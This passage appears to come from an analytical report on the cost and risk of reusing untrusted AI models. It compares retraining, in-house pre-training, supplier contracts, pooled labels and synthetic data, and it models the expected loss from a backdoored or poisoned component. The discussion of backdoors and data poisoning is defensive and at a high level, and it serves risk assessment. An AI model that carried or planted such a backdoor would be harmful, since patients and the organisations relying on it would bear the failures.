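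Repeating a model's training is cheaper than developing the model in the first place. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that the whole Olmo 3 project used 8.34 million GPU hours, excluding synthetic data generation. Experiments, failed runs and other development took 82% of that. Someone who already has the recipe could repeat the final training of the 7-billion-weight instruction model in about 251,000 GPU hours, for roughly $500,000.

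Few people, even among researchers, will repeat a training run to check a published model. In *Project Greenhouse*, Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026) set out to build search models without depending on anyone else's weights, but in one set of experiments they started from a model published by the programmer Andrej Karpathy and trusted his account of its training. They also point out that two runs of the same recipe seldom give identical weights, because of small differences in hardware and software. Repeating a run therefore can't prove that the published file came from the published recipe. It does produce a new model that the original maker never touched, so anyone who has paid for the run no longer needs the original.

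A fully open supplier can also run short of money or people. The US National Science Foundation and Nvidia awarded Ai2 $152 million for open research infrastructure, according to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026). But GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its Superintelligence team* reports that at least ten people have left Ai2 for Microsoft, including the core of the OLMo team. Bill Hilf of Ai2 told GeekWire that the cost of open research on the largest models is "extraordinary" and hard for a nonprofit to afford. Ai2 says it will continue OLMo.

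### Pre-training one's own model

A developer with a narrow task may not need a large borrowed model. Most people who build rerankers, models that put search results in a better order, start from somebody else's open weights. Lin and colleagues instead trained a model with 3.3 billion weights from scratch on 287 billion tokens of public text, then fine-tuned it on public relevance judgements. The pre-training took about 1,600 GPU hours, or $3,200.

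Lin and colleagues' model, trained from scratch, averaged 0.641 on five standard collections, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ordering. The best reranker fine-tuned from someone else's pre-trained weights scored 0.621, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.653. The models differed in size and training data, so these scores don't prove that training from scratch is better, but they show no visible loss of quality from it on this task. The model would be a poor replacement for a general assistant. Lin and colleagues also used their training collection, ClimbMix, as they found it, so they still depend on whoever assembled it.

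Another team trained a general language model with 2 billion weights on consumer graphics cards. *Puro-2B* (2026) reports a cost of $6,891 for 22,514 GPU hours, at a local price of about 30 cents an hour. Its title describes the model as a poor laboratory's version of Qwen2-1.5B, which Alibaba released in 2024, so the cheaper model is about two years behind.

Pre-training on an organisation's own unlabelled records can cost even less. *OpenMHC* (2026) pre-trained health models on wearable-sensor recordings, one of them on 83,889 weeks of data. Each run took about 3 to 45 hours on one GPU, or $6 to $90. Testing different training settings and other preliminary work for the project took another 2,200 GPU hours, or about $4,400.

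The hospital could do something similar with the unlabelled X-rays in its archive, which an outsider would have trouble poisoning. But if the archive is small, the model may be worse than one pre-trained on millions of other pictures, and the hospital would have to test this.

A cheaper solution is for the hospital to repeat the ordinary pre-training of ResNet-50 itself. Ninety passes over ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs take about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. A modern chip running at a tenth of its peak speed would finish in about eight hours, for $16. Even with several failed attempts and a few days of an engineer's time, the hospital could do this for about $5,000. The model would be as accurate as a downloaded ResNet-50, and the hospital would no longer have to trust whoever uploaded the file. It would still have to trust ImageNet's photographs, which thousands of researchers have used for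 more than a decade.

This works because ResNet-50 is small and its training data is public. A model pre-trained on 300 million private photographs would be more accurate, but the hospital could not repeat that training at any price because the photographs are private.

### Suppliers who accept duties by contract

A paid supplier can promise to fix faults, report incidents or pay for certain losses. Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* gives the average cost per task in July 2026 for a set of tests by the research firm Artificial Analysis. The table multiplies that cost by 100,000 tasks a year.

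| Model | Weights available | Cost per task | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's most capable model | Yes | $0.04 | $4,000 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Promised for later that month | $0.95 | $95,000 |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable | No | $2.75 | $275,000 |

Claude Fable was the strongest of the three, so the customer doesn't lose quality by choosing it, but the contract may cover less than the customer expects. Standard terms for AI services usually cap the supplier's liability at about a year's fees. Under that cap, a customer who had paid $275,000 for the year would recover at most 1.4% of a $20 million loss caused by a fault. A large customer can negotiate a higher cap, presumably at a higher price.

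A customer with a contract also can't see how the supplier made the model. A closed model's training data is secret and may come from the same web pages as everyone else's, and the customer can't examine its weights. The supplier can also change the service. Lin and colleagues note that Claude Fable 5 at first passed requests flagged by its safeguards, including some about biology, to a less capable model, and a hospital might notice this sooner than most customers.

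For X-rays, the equivalent is a commercial classifier from a company that is responsible for it as a medical device. That company would then choose the pre-trained model, and the hospital could ask in the contract which one it used.

### Labels and synthetic data

VinDr-CXR, a public collection from two hospitals in Vietnam, gives an idea of what careful labels cost. Three radiologists independently read each of its 15,000 training scans, and five agreed on the labels for each of its 3,000 test scans. That is 60,000 readings, or $150,000 at the earlier assumption of $2.50 each. The real work took longer because the radiologists also marked where they saw each abnormality. The extra readings mean that no single dishonest or careless radiologist decides a training label.

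Pooling spreads this cost, and the hospitals don't have to exchange their scans. In a 2021 project, twenty institutions trained a shared model to predict how much oxygen COVID-19 patients would need, using chest X-rays and other records that stayed at each site. Its AUC was on average 16% higher than those of models trained at single sites. Pooling can therefore improve quality, but each member has to trust the others, because one hospital in a group of five supplies a fifth of the data, far more than an attacker needs for a backdoor.

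Synthetic data, meaning examples written by another model, avoids most of the human labour, though it isn't always cheap. Morrison and colleagues report that Ai2 used 4.9 million GPU hours on a supercomputer to generate and filter training data for Olmo 3. (These were older chips, so the hours aren't comparable with the others.)

A developer who trains on synthetic data takes on the risks of the model that generated it, including any traits that pass through seemingly unrelated outputs. Fully open models can carry these risks too. Some of the example answers used to train Olmo 3's reasoning models came from Alibaba's Qwen models. Those answers are public, but Qwen's training data is secret, so nobody outside Alibaba can check what shaped the models that wrote them.

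Lin and colleagues used no synthetic data from other models and left open whether a model trained on such data could count as fully open. They suspect it matters whether the developer used the other model once, to make a fixed dataset, or needs it throughout training. A fixed dataset is clearly better for security, since other people can examine it and it can't change later. Their results also suggest that a teacher model isn't always necessary. RankZephyr, the borrowed-weight reranker that scored 0.621, learned from rankings by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and did slightly worse than the model trained on public judgements.

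### What it costs to avoid Chinese models

Some developers have to choose models by country of origin, whether or not origin is a good indicator of poisoning. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how much capability that choice gave up on 3 December 2026. For each leading open-weight model, Raschka looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of general ability.

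| Model | Maker | Score | Days behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model | Anthropic, United States | 368 | 0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | Moonshot, China | 337 | 93 |
| Ergo, the best American open-weight model | Amazon, United States | 323 | 177 |

A developer who wants open weights but can't use Chinese ones therefore gives up about 14 points, or three months of progress. Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December, after the House committees had found that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative. The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* reports that Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion on open-weight models over five years, so the difference may shrink further.

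Open models may lag further behind closed models than Raschka's figures show. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model for a public test, deliberately or not.

Most small developers also can't run the leading models. The files for Kimi K3 are about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware reports that running it takes at least eight of Nvidia's most expensive chips. On another index, the best open model that fit on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fit on one chip scored 23 points below. For a developer with one chip, the hardware limit probably lowers model quality more than a ban on Chinese models would, since both American and fully open models are available that fit on one chip.

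### When reuse costs less

A developer can compare these prices with the risk of reuse. Let $p$ be the chance that the untrusted component is harmful, $m$ the share of harmful components that the developer's checks miss, and $L$ the loss if one gets through. The expected loss from reuse is then $p \times m \times L$. Let $S$ be what the developer saves by reusing the component instead of a safer one, after paying for the checks. Reuse costs less on average when

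$$p \times m \times L < S, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p < \frac{S}{m \times L}$$

Suppose a company saves $500,000, which is about the price of repeating the final training of the smaller Olmo 3. Its checks catch half of all harmful components, and a harmful one that gets through would cost it $20 million. The break-even chance is

$$p = \frac{500{,}000}{0.5 \times 20{,}000{,}000} = 5\%$$

The company should reuse the component if it thinks fewer than one in 20 such components are harmful, and pay for the safer source if it thinks more are. These numbers are illustrative, as are those in the next table, where only the loss changes.

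| Use | Loss $L$ | Break-even $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Tool that sorts holiday photographs | $200,000 | None: reuse always costs less |
| Photo-sorting in a large commercial service | $5 million | 20% |
| Diagnostic system in one hospital group | $20 million | 5% |
| Diagnostic system sold to hundreds of hospitals | $1 billion | 0.1% |

For the holiday photographs, even a component certain to be harmful would cost $100,000 on average, a fifth of the saving. In a widely sold diagnostic system, the same component would cost more on average than it saved if the chance that it was harmful exceeded 1 in 1,000. This difference is the main argument for applying a strict rule only where failure is serious.

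$S$ should include any difference in quality. Suppose the safer model would miss five more collapsed lungs a year, each causing harm that the hospital values at $50,000. That adds $250,000 a year to the saving from reuse, and over a few years the total could exceed the price of the components. The safer source may also carry some risk. If 1% of safer components were harmful and the checks missed half of those too, the 5% in the example would rise to 6%.

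The formula also gives the value of a check. Lowering the missed share from $m_1$ to $m_2$ saves $p \times (m_1 - m_2) \times L$ on average. If the loss is $20 million and the chance of a harmful component is 1%, a check that catches half of such components is worth $100,000. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the same check is worth $100.

For malicious code, $p$ can at least be roughly estimated, at about 12 per million new models. A developer who opened a new model at random and stood to lose $20 million if it were malicious would have an expected loss of $240. That is small, but choosing a safe file format is usually free, so it is still worth doing.

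The hospital's choice looks different because its safer source is cheap. Training its own ResNet-50 would cost about $5,000, and no reliable check exists for backdoors in the downloaded version, so $m$ is close to 1. With a loss of $20 million, the break-even chance is 0.025%, or one in 4,000. A signed ResNet-50 from a well-known laboratory probably carries a lower risk than that. Nobody has grounds for the same confidence in an X-ray model from an unknown account, so the hospital would do better to train its own model or use the laboratory's.

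### Where the rule misleads

No one has measured $p$ for learned backdoors, but this matters less when the break-even figure is high. Nothing in the scans or incident reports suggests that one in 20 popular models has a backdoor, so the company in the 5% example can reuse a popular component without knowing $p$ exactly. If the break-even figure is 0.1%, the evidence is too weak to show whether $p$ is below it, particularly for obscure models. The value of $m$ is also uncertain, because researchers measure it on backdoors they planted themselves.

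The chance of an attack also depends on the size of the loss. An attacker choosing a single target will prefer one where a failure does a lot of damage. The average chance across all models on a hub therefore understates the risk to a bank or a ministry, and probably overstates the risk to someone sorting photographs.

Developers also tend to count only their own losses. Suppose the company with the $20 million risk would pay $2 million itself and patients would bear the rest. Its own break-even chance rises to 50%, while the break-even chance for everyone together is still 5%. If the actual chance is between 5% and 50%, the company gains from reuse, but other people lose more than it gains. Bankruptcy has the same effect, because a firm with only $2 million can't pay $20 million even if a court orders it to.

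The last difficulty is that many developers use the same model. The ATOM project, which tracks open models, found that 70% of new models derived from existing ones between late 2023 and March 2026 were based on Qwen, according to Technically's *What's going on with open weight models*. If one hospital's classifier fails, radiologists elsewhere can help reread the scans. But if 1,000 hospitals have to switch off the same model on the same day, none has radiologists to spare, and each loses more than it would have lost alone. If each loses ten times as much, the break-even chance falls from 5% to 0.5%. If the true chance were 1%, every hospital that assumed it would fail alone would wrongly decide to reuse the model.

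A group of 1,000 organisations could instead share the cost of training their own model. At $2 an hour, the 8.34 million GPU hours used for Olmo 3, including failed experiments, would cost about $16.7 million, or $16,700 per organisation, before salaries and the cost of generating data. The organisations would know exactly how their model was made, though they would still all depend on one model.
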